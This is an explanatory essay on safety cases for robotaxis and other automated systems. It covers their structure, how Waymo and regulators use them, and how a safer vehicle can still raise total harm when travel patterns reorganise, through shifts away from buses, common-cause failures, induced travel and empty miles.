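# Safety cases for single AI components and the risks that arise when the whole system reorganises

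## What a safety case is and what it claims

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it. A regulator, an auditor or the company's own board reads it before deciding whether the system may go into service. Operators of chemical plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. Developers of driverless cars now write them, and some developers of general AI models have begun to.

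When an AI system takes over a job such as driving a taxi, its developer typically argues that it does the job at least as safely as a person did. This claim covers only one part of a larger system. City traffic also includes other drivers, pedestrians, tow crews and people deciding whether to travel at all, and any of them may act differently once taxis drive themselves. Safer taxis therefore won't necessarily make the streets safer, and whether they do depends partly on what the taxi's safety case covers.

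Safety cases developed in industries where a single accident can kill many people. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces them to British rules of the 1980s that required chemical companies to explain in writing how they controlled the major hazards of a site. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence included safety cases in its standards for military equipment, and British railway operators became subject to a similar requirement in 1994. For driverless vehicles the main reference is UL 4600, a standard that the American testing body Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020. It lets developers choose the technology but requires them to argue that the result is safe, which suits a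 field where the technology is too new for detailed rules about how to build it.

### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement about the system that could be true or false, such as "the car stops when its main computer fails". Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test results, engineering analyses, inspection records or data from operation. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Wagner and Carlan describe how an author splits the top claim into sub-claims, and splits those again, until evidence directly supports each one. Many engineers draw the result as a tree, using a graphical language called Goal Structuring Notation.

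Such arguments are usually inductive, so their premises make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it. A thousand successful braking tests do not prove that the next one will succeed. A case can go wrong because its reasoning is weak or a premise is false, and a premise that was true at launch can become false when the software or the city changes. Wagner and Carlan therefore want authors to supplement the evidence for their claims with indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim may no longer hold.

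A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as driving too close to cyclists. It leads to harm only if somebody is exposed to it and nothing brings the situation under control in time. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The context of a safety case is the use and setting to which its claims apply. An assumption is a statement the author takes as true without proving it, perhaps because it concerns people or equipment outside the developer's control.

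### The operational design domain

For an automated vehicle, the operational design domain (ODD) provides much of the context. The ODD is the set of conditions in which the vehicle is approved to drive, and it typically specifies areas, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. On 21 November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger ODD for Waymo, a robotaxi company. According to a 2026 filing by Waymo, the expansion included San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of the state, and allowed the company to deploy a new vehicle, the Ojai.

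Narrowing the ODD is one way to control risk. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), who are Waymo safety staff, give the example of dense fog, which the company can leave out of a software release until it has more confidence in the vehicle's performance. They also point out that the same ODD can involve different conditions in different places. Rain up to a certain intensity may be within the domain everywhere, but some cities get more of it than others.

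An operational design domain (ODD) describes what a single vehicle may meet on the road, but it does not normally specify how many vehicles there will be or how people will respond to them.

### How safe is safe enough

The usual test for an automated vehicle is that it should do no worse than a competent human driver, a standard engineers call positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, credit the idea to an ethics commission of the German transport ministry, which concluded in 2017 that a government should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving.

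The test is hard to apply because the result depends on which human driver, car and road are chosen for comparison. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A new robotaxi on dry city streets will look good beside a national average that includes old cars, snow and drunk drivers. The comparison can also hide where an improvement comes from. If every robotaxi has automatic emergency braking and most human-driven cars lack it, the fleet may beat the average even though the computer drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle.

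Deaths are also too rare to show early on how safe a fleet is. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at roughly one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would need to cover about 220 million miles without a death before its operator could say with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than average. So before launch, and for some time after, a developer has to rely on data from less severe crashes, simulation and engineering analysis.

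Koopman and Widen regard positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient, and they add five criteria:

- The vehicle should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups. Halving road deaths would not be acceptable if all the remaining victims were children getting on or off school buses.
- It should almost never drive in a way that would count as negligent in a person.
- The developer should follow the industry's own safety standards.
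- Regulators should be satisfied about each particular dangerous behaviour, and not only about the total.
- The developer should deal with questions of ethics and fairness, including who answers for a crash.

Regulators mostly use a broader phrase, "absence of unreasonable risk", but they still judge what is unreasonable by comparison with human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examines two sets of rules, UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426. Both define safety this way and use human driving performance as the baseline.

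### A robotaxi example

Suppose a company wants to run 300 robotaxis in a mid-sized city. The company, its safety case and all the numbers here are invented. The operational design domain (ODD) covers mapped city streets with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, by day and night, in rain but not in snow or dense fog. When a vehicle cannot interpret a scene, it can request guidance from remote assistance, staff who advise the vehicle from a distance but do not steer it.

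The top claim is that, within this ODD, the robotaxi has no more injury crashes per million miles than a competent human driver would have on the same streets. The company estimates the human rate at 2. The top claim assumes that the robotaxis' miles replace miles that human drivers would otherwise have driven. The other four written assumptions belong to the sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Written assumption |
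|---|---|---|
| Driving: the robotaxi avoids injury crashes at least as well as a competent human driver | Simulated conflicts, scored against a model of an attentive driver; 10 million driverless miles in a similar city, with 10 injury crashes | Other road users behave as they did during testing |
| Faults: if a part fails or the weather leaves the ODD, the robotaxi reaches a minimal risk condition (a stable state, often a stop) | Analysis of how each part can fail; track tests with deliberate faults | Faults affect one vehicle at a time |
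| Remote assistance: staff answer each request before the waiting vehicle becomes a danger | Training records; response times from a trial | Requests arrive at about the rate seen in the trial, so somebody is free to answer |
| Recovery: the company clears stranded vehicles and corrects new hazards quickly | Towing contracts; drills with the fire service; a plan for a gradual launch | Tow crews, police and replacement drivers remain as available as they are today |

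These sub-claims support the top claim roughly as follows. The robotaxi could harm a passenger or bystander because it drives badly, because something in it breaks, because it waits too long for guidance, or because it stops in a dangerous place and nobody removes it. If the company has dealt with each of these risks, and can correct whatever it failed to foresee, the injury rate should stay below that of human drivers.

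The strongest piece of evidence is the record from the other city. At the human rate, 10 million miles would produce about 20 injury crashes, and the robotaxis had 10. If they were no safer than human drivers, and crashes happened independently, a result that good would come up only about 1% of the time. The result still has to hold in the new city and for the newer software the company wants to launch. It is also very weak evidence about deaths.

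Even this small case is much more useful than a bare assurance that the cars are safe. A critic who thinks the two cities are too different can challenge that step alone. The claim also has limits, so if the company later wants to drive in snow, it has to make a new argument with new evidence. The assumptions are written down, so people can check them. For instance, the company could count the requests that wait longer than 30 seconds and pull vehicles off the road if the number climbs.

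### What Waymo has published

A real developer's case is far larger. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo constructs its own. The top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and beneath it hazards are sorted into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot left by the placement of sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as a malicious person getting into a car.

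Waymo states an acceptance criterion for each method of testing, the standard that the results have to meet. It then argues that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the vehicle meets it. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one such method, in which engineers run a new software version through simulated conflicts, add up the collisions and serious injuries, and compare the result with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. The test covers only conflicts that another road user starts, and only a vehicle in working order, so other methods have to cover the rest.

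Favarò and colleagues' safety case covers the whole ride-hailing service, including dispatch, roadside help and remote assistance as well as the car. They also address a criticism by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to gather favourable evidence. Waymo's tables of claims therefore have columns for limitations and counter-arguments, and the staff who write the case are separate from those who run the tests. These are sensible precautions, though the writers and reviewers all work for Waymo.

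The main addition since then is the 2025 paper, in which Favarò and colleagues list the twelve acceptance criteria that form the branches of the case. They include predicted collision risk, cybersecurity, compliance with traffic law, and interactions with pedestrians and cyclists. Another, "impeded progress", covers improper stops and stranded vehicles, including the delay they cause to others. The case also covers more than how well one car drives, because Waymo counts the size of the deployment as part of the context, and its safety board can cap the fleet's total mileage and divide it among cities.

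The paper gives no numerical targets. It calls for industry and regulators to agree on the measures first, and describes the final judgement as a qualitative weighing of all twelve criteria. *Safe to Deploy* (Waymo, 2025) adds that the company checks its predictions against its crash record after launch, and concedes that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed policies and interviewed staff to see whether Waymo's process met industry guidance and an international standard. The audit is good evidence that Waymo follows a serious procedure, but much weaker evidence that its conclusions are right. Outsiders can't easily judge the conclusions for themselves, because Waymo has published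 its method but not the case itself.

### What regulators now require

In 2026 the safety case became a formal requirement in some places. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require manufacturers to prepare a structured safety case for their hardware, software and operations. The rules also let the DMV limit a fleet's size, location and speed when public safety requires it. Manufacturers submit a description of the case and how their evidence supports it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be too technical and voluminous to submit. It also says that manufacturers must keep refining the case for as long as the system is in use.

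On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation also rests on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). At a session in March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group had explained that the drafts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service, according to a record kept by the rule-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal for a companion technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires the manufacturer to show that the automated system can safely perform the entire task of driving. A document that shows this is a component safety case, meaning one whose main claim concerns a single part of a larger system.

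## Why a safer part need not make a safer system

A component safety case can show that a robotaxi causes fewer injuries per mile, but the total number of injuries in the city also depends on how far the robotaxis drive, how their passengers would otherwise have travelled, and how everyone else responds.

### From a lower rate to a lower total

To compare the city before and after, add up the expected harm from each activity in it:

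H = Σ (Eᵢ × rᵢ × sᵢ)

H is the total expected harm in a year, and i stands for an activity such as taxi or bus travel. E is the activity's exposure, meaning how much of it takes place, for example in miles. The harm rate r is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and s is the average severity of one event.

The argument that a safer taxi makes a safer city has two premises. The first is that the robotaxi has a lower harm rate than the driver it replaces. The second, often unstated, is that nothing else in the sum gets worse. If both are true, the total falls. When only the taxi's rate changes, from r to r′, H changes by E × s × (r′ − r), which is negative whenever r′ is below r.

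The unspoken premise covers a lot of ground. It amounts to five assumptions:

1. The amount and kind of use stay the same. Cheaper or easier taxi rides raise E for taxis, and riders who switch from something else change E there too.
2. Failures stay scattered. If many vehicles fail together, each failure can do more damage than it would alone, which raises s.
3. Support is there when needed. Remote staff, tow crews and firefighters keep small failures small, but only if they are free to come.
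4. The people and reserves around the role carry on as before. If replacement drivers leave the trade, or pedestrians grow careless because robotaxis always brake, harm can rise in places that nobody automated.
5. The automated parts interact no worse than the people did. A robotaxi's harm rate may depend on how many other robotaxis it meets, so a rate from a fleet of 30 may not hold for 3,000.

Even if one of these is false, the total number of injuries may still fall. If the injury rate halves, taxi travel would have to double before taxis injured as many people as they used to. Some changes will also reduce injuries, for instance if bad drivers switch to taxis. But to tell whether the total has fallen, the developer needs to know how large each change is, and the vehicle's own record does not contain that information.

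### An example with taxis and buses

In the invented city with 300 robotaxis, human taxi drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles, robotaxis have 1, and buses have 0.1 per million passenger-miles. For simplicity, each taxi always carries one passenger, and all injury crashes are equally severe. The new service is cheap and quick, so passengers move 10 million miles of travel a year from buses to taxis.

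| Activity | Passenger-miles before | Injury crashes before | Passenger-miles after | Injury crashes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis | 8 million, at a rate of 2 | 16 | 18 million, at a rate of 1 | 18 |
| Buses | 30 million, at a rate of 0.1 | 3 | 20 million, at a rate of 0.1 | 2 |
| Total | 38 million | 19 | 38 million | 20 |

The injury crash rate per taxi mile has halved and people travel no further than before, yet the city has one more injury crash a year. The robotaxi company's top claim is still true, but the company wrongly assumed in writing that robotaxi miles replace miles a person would have driven in a taxi or car.

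The result depends heavily on where the passengers come from. Total injuries rise only if more than about 8.9 million miles move from buses. If the same 10 million miles had come from private cars with a rate of 2, injury crashes across all three kinds of travel would have fallen from 39 to 21. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, regard the loss of bus and train passengers as a real possibility, because human-driven cars are already far more dangerous than mass transit. They add that transit could also lose funding, which would push more people onto the roads.

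### Rare large losses

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose each of the 300 robotaxis has a 1% chance of getting stuck on any given day, so that three get stuck on an average day. If they get stuck for unrelated reasons, ten or more will do so on only about one day in a thousand, and tow crews who can clear ten a day will nearly always keep up. Suppose instead that all 300 depend on one server, which fails one day in a hundred. The average is still three a day, but when the server fails, all 300 get stuck and the crews can clear only ten that day. The other 290 stay in the road and hold up ambulances, so each stuck vehicle does more harm than it would have done alone.

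Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that many units fail at once for the same reason. It can defeat backups that look independent. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight from Miami because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the oil plugs of every engine.

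A rare loss may also be missing from the measured rate. Suppose the robotaxis take over only the 8 million taxi miles and record 8 injury crashes a year, where human drivers had 16. If a bad software update has a 5% chance each year of causing another 200, the true expected figure is 18 a year, which is worse than the human drivers' 16. Yet there is a 90% chance that two years of records will show no sign of the problem. More miles of the same kind reveal such a risk only slowly, because detecting it depends on how many chances the shared fault has had to occur.

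### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson reached a similar conclusion from studying accidents. Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) distinguishes reliability from safety, which engineers often confuse. Reliability is the probability that something does what its specification requires, over a given time and in given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which Leveson defines as unplanned and unacceptable losses. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on its own, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Similarly, firing a gun is more dangerous in a crowded mall than in an empty desert, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places.

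The accepted explanation is that NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed without any part failing. The landing legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, which was normal for that equipment. The software treated the signal as a sign of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented it. Greater reliability can even make an accident worse, because a stronger pressure tank bursts less often (r falls) but at a higher pressure (s rises).

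People's decisions can combine in the same way. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge after leaving port with its doors open. According to an analysis used by Dulac and colleagues, the people who decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable did not know how their choices affected one another. Each choice could look reasonable to the person who made it.

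Engineers usually study a system by dividing it up, examining the parts and combining the results. Leveson argues that this works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together, if no feedback loops connect them, and if they fit together in simple ways. The five assumptions apply those conditions to an automated role. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which managers, operators, regulators and equipment have to keep the behaviour of the parts within safe limits even as the system changes. The hazard-analysis method STPA builds on this idea.

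She also borrows the term "asynchronous evolution" for what happens when one part of a system changes and the others do not keep up. In 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighter pilots were using new jam-resistant radios, which were an improvement in themselves but could not communicate with the older radios in the helicopters.

Leveson calls statements about the safety of a valve meaningless without information about its context. She accepts that a part's safety can be defined for a specific environment, so a component safety case can still be useful. For example, a robotaxi's injury rate on the streets of one city is a good measurement, but only for that city as it was during the trial.

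### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

Leveson advised the American presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Many people were then urging the United States to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. Leveson (2011) examined the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and later summarised her arguments in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list (Leveson, 2014). She put confirmation bias, the tendency to gather favourable evidence, first among them and added that reviewers share it.

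Leveson's other objections are more practical. A regulator needs more expertise and staff to judge whatever argument a company chooses to make than to check compliance with fixed rules. By her count, Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She also pointed out that nobody had shown safety cases to work better than detailed rules, and that civil aviation, with one of the best accident records of any industry, relied on rules.

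Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to develop the British offshore regime, objected in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, first written in 2011, that Leveson's paper gave no source for its statement that offshore oil had seen much higher accident rates under safety cases, and that North Sea data did not support it. He argued that detailed rules have the same problem of proof, since whoever writes them has to assume that people who follow them will be safe. He also thought that Britain and Australia already did most of what she recommended. Wilkinson had a stake in the regime he was defending, but he was right that an unsourced comparison is weak evidence. He and Leveson agree that rigorous studies are scarce, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also found little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve.

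Both sides can cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes the official review, which found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was virtually worthless as a safety tool. The review also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Hawkins proposes a stricter procedure in which the people writing a safety case look for challenges to each step of the argument before starting the next, an independent reviewer examines the result, and the operator keeps it up to date.

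That should reduce confirmation bias, but it does not by itself determine how widely the author must look. Even a very sceptical author who studies only the robotaxi may never think to count bus passengers.

### Where the system ends

A system boundary is the line between what an analysis examines and what it takes as given. In *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021) point out that where the boundary lies depends on the purpose of the analysis. For an engineer who wants to know how well a car drives, the system may consist of sensors, computers and actuators. For someone assessing a whole transport service, it also includes other traffic, the emergency services, the roads and the effect on public transport. Burton and colleagues want analysts to choose a provisional boundary and move it if something outside it turns out to matter.

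Part of their reason is that traffic is a complex system, by which they mean that its parts interact to produce behaviour nobody would predict from knowing the parts and their interactions. One example is the motorway jam that seems to form out of nothing. Complex systems can also organise themselves. When people adapt to automated vehicles, they become parts of a larger system that nobody designed.

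On some British motorways, a red X above a lane tells drivers to leave it. Burton and colleagues noticed that the rules then being prepared for automated lane-keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane without the driver's help, did not cover these signs or require the car to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore comply with the rules and still drive past a red X. Burton and colleagues also asked how human drivers would respond to seeing this. If some followed the car, drivers who had previously obeyed the sign would endanger anyone working in the closed lane.

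Burton and McDermid (2023) argue in *Closing the gaps* that past data become an unreliable guide to future risk when both a system and its surroundings keep changing. They suggest starting from a French principle known as GAMAB, under which a new system must be, overall, at least as safe as the one it replaces. The operator would then track a set of risk indicators after launch, and the targets would change as use grew. If "overall" means the whole city, the robotaxis in the example fail the GAMAB test, although they pass it when safety is measured per mile.

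A safer part can lead to a less safe system even when the system is not complex in this strong sense. A transport planner with a decent passenger survey could have predicted the switch from buses to taxis and then calculated its effect on overall safety. Ordinary forecasting can therefore identify some of these problems in advance, provided that someone is responsible for doing it.

### Redefining safety for automated vehicles

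Koopman and Widen propose redefining safety. They describe automated vehicles as members of an ad hoc system of systems, a collection of vehicles, fire crews, phone networks and road users that came together without a common designer. A vehicle that doesn't hit anything is safe in a narrow sense, but it can still cause trouble for others in the system. By August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. The incidents delayed and distracted crews, though nobody had definitively shown that any incident harmed a person.

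Their new definition treats safety as satisfying a set of constraints rather than minimising risk. As with their five criteria, low overall risk is not enough, and constraints can also come from the people whom the vehicles affect. "Loss" now includes harm to society outside the vehicle, and "risk" includes patterns of loss, such as many losses at once or losses that fall mostly on one group. A safety case then has to show that the vehicle meets all the constraints. It can no longer limit its claim to a given operating environment, because the vehicle must also respond acceptably outside that environment.

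Koopman and Widen concede that a vehicle developer usually lacks the resources to analyse every hazard of the wider system. They prefer simple rules of behaviour. For example, a robotaxi might have to pull out of the way whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, and avoid a street where another robotaxi is stuck.

Such rules would probably prevent a good deal of harm, and a developer can test them. They work less well for harm that does not come from how any single vehicle behaves. For example, no driving rule will stop passengers from giving up the bus. The definition allows limits on exposure, which could include a cap on fleet size, but somebody outside the company would first have to identify the problem and set the limit.

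### What counts as reorganisation risk

Reorganisation risk arises because people, firms or machines change what they do once a machine takes over a role. It is close to what some writers on AI governance call structural risk. Two tests help to identify it. The risk would remain even if the machine met its specification, and it would disappear if the machine took over one person's task while everything else stayed as it was. The passengers who leave the bus are a clear case, but others are harder to classify.

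A component fault can look much like a reorganisation failure to an onlooker. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, lost track of the person and then dragged them while pulling over. That was a failure of the vehicle. They also describe a group of robotaxis that blocked a San Francisco street, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the phone network. This resembles a communications fault, yet each car may have been in working order and may have stopped as its designers intended. The blockage was possible because many vehicles relied on the same network, which the drivers they replaced had not needed in order to drive, so it belongs mainly under reorganisation risk.

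Reorganisation risk is harder to distinguish from misuse. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. As Burton and colleagues recount, the car's software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that it could not avoid a collision, and Uber had set it not to brake in that situation, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber relied on the safety driver to step in. But it had changed the driver's job from driving to watching a machine drive, and people who watch a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention. The car had also misclassified the pedestrian several times, so the accident involved both a technical failure and a reorganised job. Misuse would be the better description if most people in that seat would have stayed alert.

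An accident can also happen when every part of a system behaves as it did before. Two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002 after an on-board collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller gave conflicting advice. One pilot followed the device and the other followed the controller. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the aircraft would have missed each other if both pilots had followed the same source. This was an interaction accident, even though the device was an addition to the cockpit, because the two sources could have conflicted on the device's first day in service, with every pilot and controller working as before. If controllers had begun to leave less space between aircraft because they trusted the device, the extra danger would have been reorganisation risk.

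Before launch, an analyst can study two procedures that conflict, but not habits that people have not yet formed.

### Does a good safety case already cover this?

A defender of safety cases could reply that a good one already lists its context and assumptions, so it omits nothing. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump. The top claim in its safety case is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and separate notes define which pump this is, what counts as routine use and how far the maker must reduce the risk. The claim does not cover any other use. By the same reasoning, the robotaxi company made no mistake about bus passengers, because it assumed that robotaxi miles would replace human-driven ones and made no claim about what would happen if they did not.

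This defends the company that wrote the safety case but is of little use to the city. The company has shown that the service is acceptably safe if certain assumptions hold. Launching the service can make one of those assumptions false, and the argument, though still valid, then no longer applies to the actual streets. The low fares and short waits that make the robotaxis successful also draw passengers off the buses. The insulin pump has no comparable effect, because one patient's use of it does not change what counts as routine use for the next patient.

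In other fields, assumptions have usually become false because someone later made a separate decision. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's motion-tracking software unchanged in Ariane 5, which flew a different path, and the new rocket was lost shortly after launch. Makers of pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who would lie still while a doctor programmed the device, but doctors later began implanting them in children. Leveson recommends recording assumptions so that people can find and revisit them. In both cases, a reviewer could have checked the new plan against such a record. With the robotaxis, there may be no later decision to review, because putting them into service sets off the change.

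Recording an assumption also achieves little if nobody can tell what depends on it. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* reported that many engineers had no systematic way to work out how a change affects a safety argument.

The objection succeeds when the deployment cannot influence the assumption, as robotaxis cannot influence how often it rains. It also succeeds when the deployment is too small to matter. A trial of 30 robotaxis, at the same annual mileage per vehicle, would cover 1.8 million miles a year and could not take 8.9 million from the buses. For a larger fleet, it succeeds if somebody measures whether the assumption still holds and has the power to act in time. Burton and colleagues call for such continuous checking. The company could ask passengers how they would otherwise have travelled, and stop adding vehicles well before the total reached 8.9 million miles.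 But it would have to act while the change was still reversible, because shrinking the fleet would not restore bus routes that the operator had already cut for lack of passengers.

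## When safer driving leads to more driving

The hypothetical company with 300 robotaxis assumed that its miles would replace miles people would otherwise have driven. Many transport researchers expect automated vehicles to also add miles, because people travel more when they don't have to drive and because the cars can drive with nobody inside.

### Why automation adds miles

Induced travel is travel that happens only because travelling has become easier or cheaper. Automation makes it easier mainly by freeing the driver's time. Taiebat, Stolper and Xu (2019), in *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use*, cite figures in which time makes up 45% of the running cost of a car trip and fuel only 19%. Someone who can work or sleep on the way loses less by spending an hour in the car. AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous Vehicles Could Create More Gridlock* (2026) gives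 the example of a worker who used to refuse commutes over 30 minutes but may now accept 60. That worker can also move further out of the city, which makes other trips longer.

Automation also lets people who cannot drive travel by car. Taiebat and colleagues cite an estimate that the old, the young and people with certain medical conditions could add up to 14% to American car travel. Other passengers will switch from buses and trains, which adds car miles even though their journeys are not new.

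Empty miles, which a vehicle drives with no passenger on board, are separate from the extra travel that safer driving leads to. A robotaxi that goes three miles to collect somebody has driven three empty miles, even if that person would have made the same trip in an ordinary taxi. The two overlap when, for example, a family sends its car across town alone on an errand that nobody would have bothered to drive. Both raise exposure, but a company can reduce empty miles with better dispatching or more parking, neither of which will stop people from travelling more.

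### Chauffeurs as stand-ins for driverless cars

To observe these changes before anyone could buy a driverless car, researchers in the pilot *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* gave 13 people from the San Francisco Bay Area 60 free hours of a chauffeur's time to use within seven days. The group included millennials, people with families and retirees. The researchers tracked their travel during that week, the week before and the week after. With the chauffeur, people made more trips, especially in the evening and over longer distances, and the chauffeur was alone in the car for a substantial share of the miles. Taiebat and colleagues put the increase in vehicle miles at between 4% and 341%, with a central estimate of 83%. In a group of 13, one unusual person can shift the average considerably.

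*Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility* (Harb, Walker and Malik, 2021) describes a larger experiment with 43 households around Sacramento. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Study Utilizing a Chauffeur Service to Mimic Fully Automated Vehicle Travel*, the researchers picked them from 4,010 households that had answered an earlier travel survey and agreed to further contact. Each household recorded its travel for an ordinary week with a phone app and a GPS device. Then 34 households had a chauffeur for 60 hours in one week, and the other nine had one for two weeks so the researchers could see whether the changes lasted. All the households then recorded a second ordinary week.

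With the chauffeur, vehicle miles rose by 60%. Over half of the rise came from trips on which the chauffeur was alone, running an errand or taking the car home to avoid paying for parking. Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, also report that trips by public transport fell by 70%, ride-hailing by 55%, cycling by 38% and walking by 10%.

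Many of the extra miles did people a lot of good. Vehicle miles rose by 121% in households with retirees and by 137% in the households that had driven least. Older and disabled participants could travel at night, go further, and stop planning their days around a bus timetable. A city that tried to prevent all induced travel would take these benefits away from them.

The households were volunteers, and people who have a chauffeur for only a week may cram in trips they would otherwise have spread over months. But a week is too short for anyone to move to a distant suburb. The experiments also imitated a private car that is always at hand, whereas a robotaxi passenger pays for each trip. They are therefore good evidence that people will send empty cars on errands if they can, but only a weak guide to how much driving robotaxis will add.

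### Forecasts

Taiebat and colleagues took a different approach. They used a national survey covering 114,923 American households to estimate elasticities, which measure how much driving changes when its cost changes by 1%. They found an elasticity of about −0.1 for fuel and −0.4 for time, so a 10% fall in the cost of time goes with roughly 4% more driving. If automation raises fuel economy by a fraction X and cuts the cost of travel time by a fraction Y, the increase in driving is:

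Increase = (1 + X)^0.1 × (1 − Y)^−0.4 − 1

The study considers fuel economy gains of up to 20% and cuts of up to 60% in the cost of travel time, the limits found in earlier research. At the top of both ranges, the formula gives 1.2^0.1 × 0.4^−0.4 − 1, or 47% more driving. At the bottom, where the cost of travel time barely changes, the increase is only 2%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the cut in time cost, which nobody has measured well. The richest households respond most, with a maximum increase of 58%, compared with 35% for the poorest.

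The forecast assumes that everyone owns an automated car. It leaves out empty trips, people who do not already drive, and the congestion that would discourage some of the extra driving. Taiebat and colleagues inferred the value of people's time from their income and make no strong claim to precision.

Engineers Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington combined 26 studies in a meta-analysis, *Navigating the Future of Transportation*. Lopez (2026) reports in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* that the average increase in vehicle miles was 5.95%. The increase was about 5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for unshared ones.

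Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, objects that most of these studies are simulations. Their designers assume that automation makes travel time less burdensome, so the models predict more travel. Few of the studies use real fares or the behaviour of real robotaxi passengers. This is a serious criticism of the 6% figure, because averaging 26 models does not remove an assumption that most of them share. It doesn't apply to the chauffeur experiments, where people did travel more.

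The estimates also differ because they measure different things. The Sacramento figure includes empty trips and covers households with a car available all week. Taiebat and colleagues count neither empty trips nor bus passengers who switch to cars. Results from models of a whole region depend heavily on whether strangers agree to share a ride, how much parking costs and whether automated cars improve traffic flow. One model of the Seattle area that Taiebat and colleagues list gives results ranging from a 30% fall in vehicle miles to a 20% rise. The 6% average is therefore a poor guide for a particular city.

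### Waymo's empty miles

California requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage, so at least the miles driven without passengers are on record. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips. The cars carried passengers for 53.6% of those miles. For the rest, they were driving to a pick-up or moving around while waiting for a request.

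Waymo's cars carried a passenger for only 36% of their miles in the first month. That share then rose, but it has stayed between 55% and 57% since mid-2025. Empty driving per trip fell from 5.1 miles to 2.8 over the whole period. Human ride-hailing drivers also cover more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, according to an estimate that Abdelhalim cites, so Waymo's recent share of 43–45% empty miles is not unusual.

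Researchers at Hunter College in New York reached a less favourable result, according to Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic*. Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Uber and Lyft cars in New York. At those rates, carrying the same New York passengers in robotaxis would take about 15% more driving (1.71 ÷ 1.49). However, the two rates come from very different places, and a dense city probably offers the next passenger sooner but has fewer places to wait. Robotaxis in California spend about 58% of their empty time parked, and the researchers doubted that they could park that much in New York.

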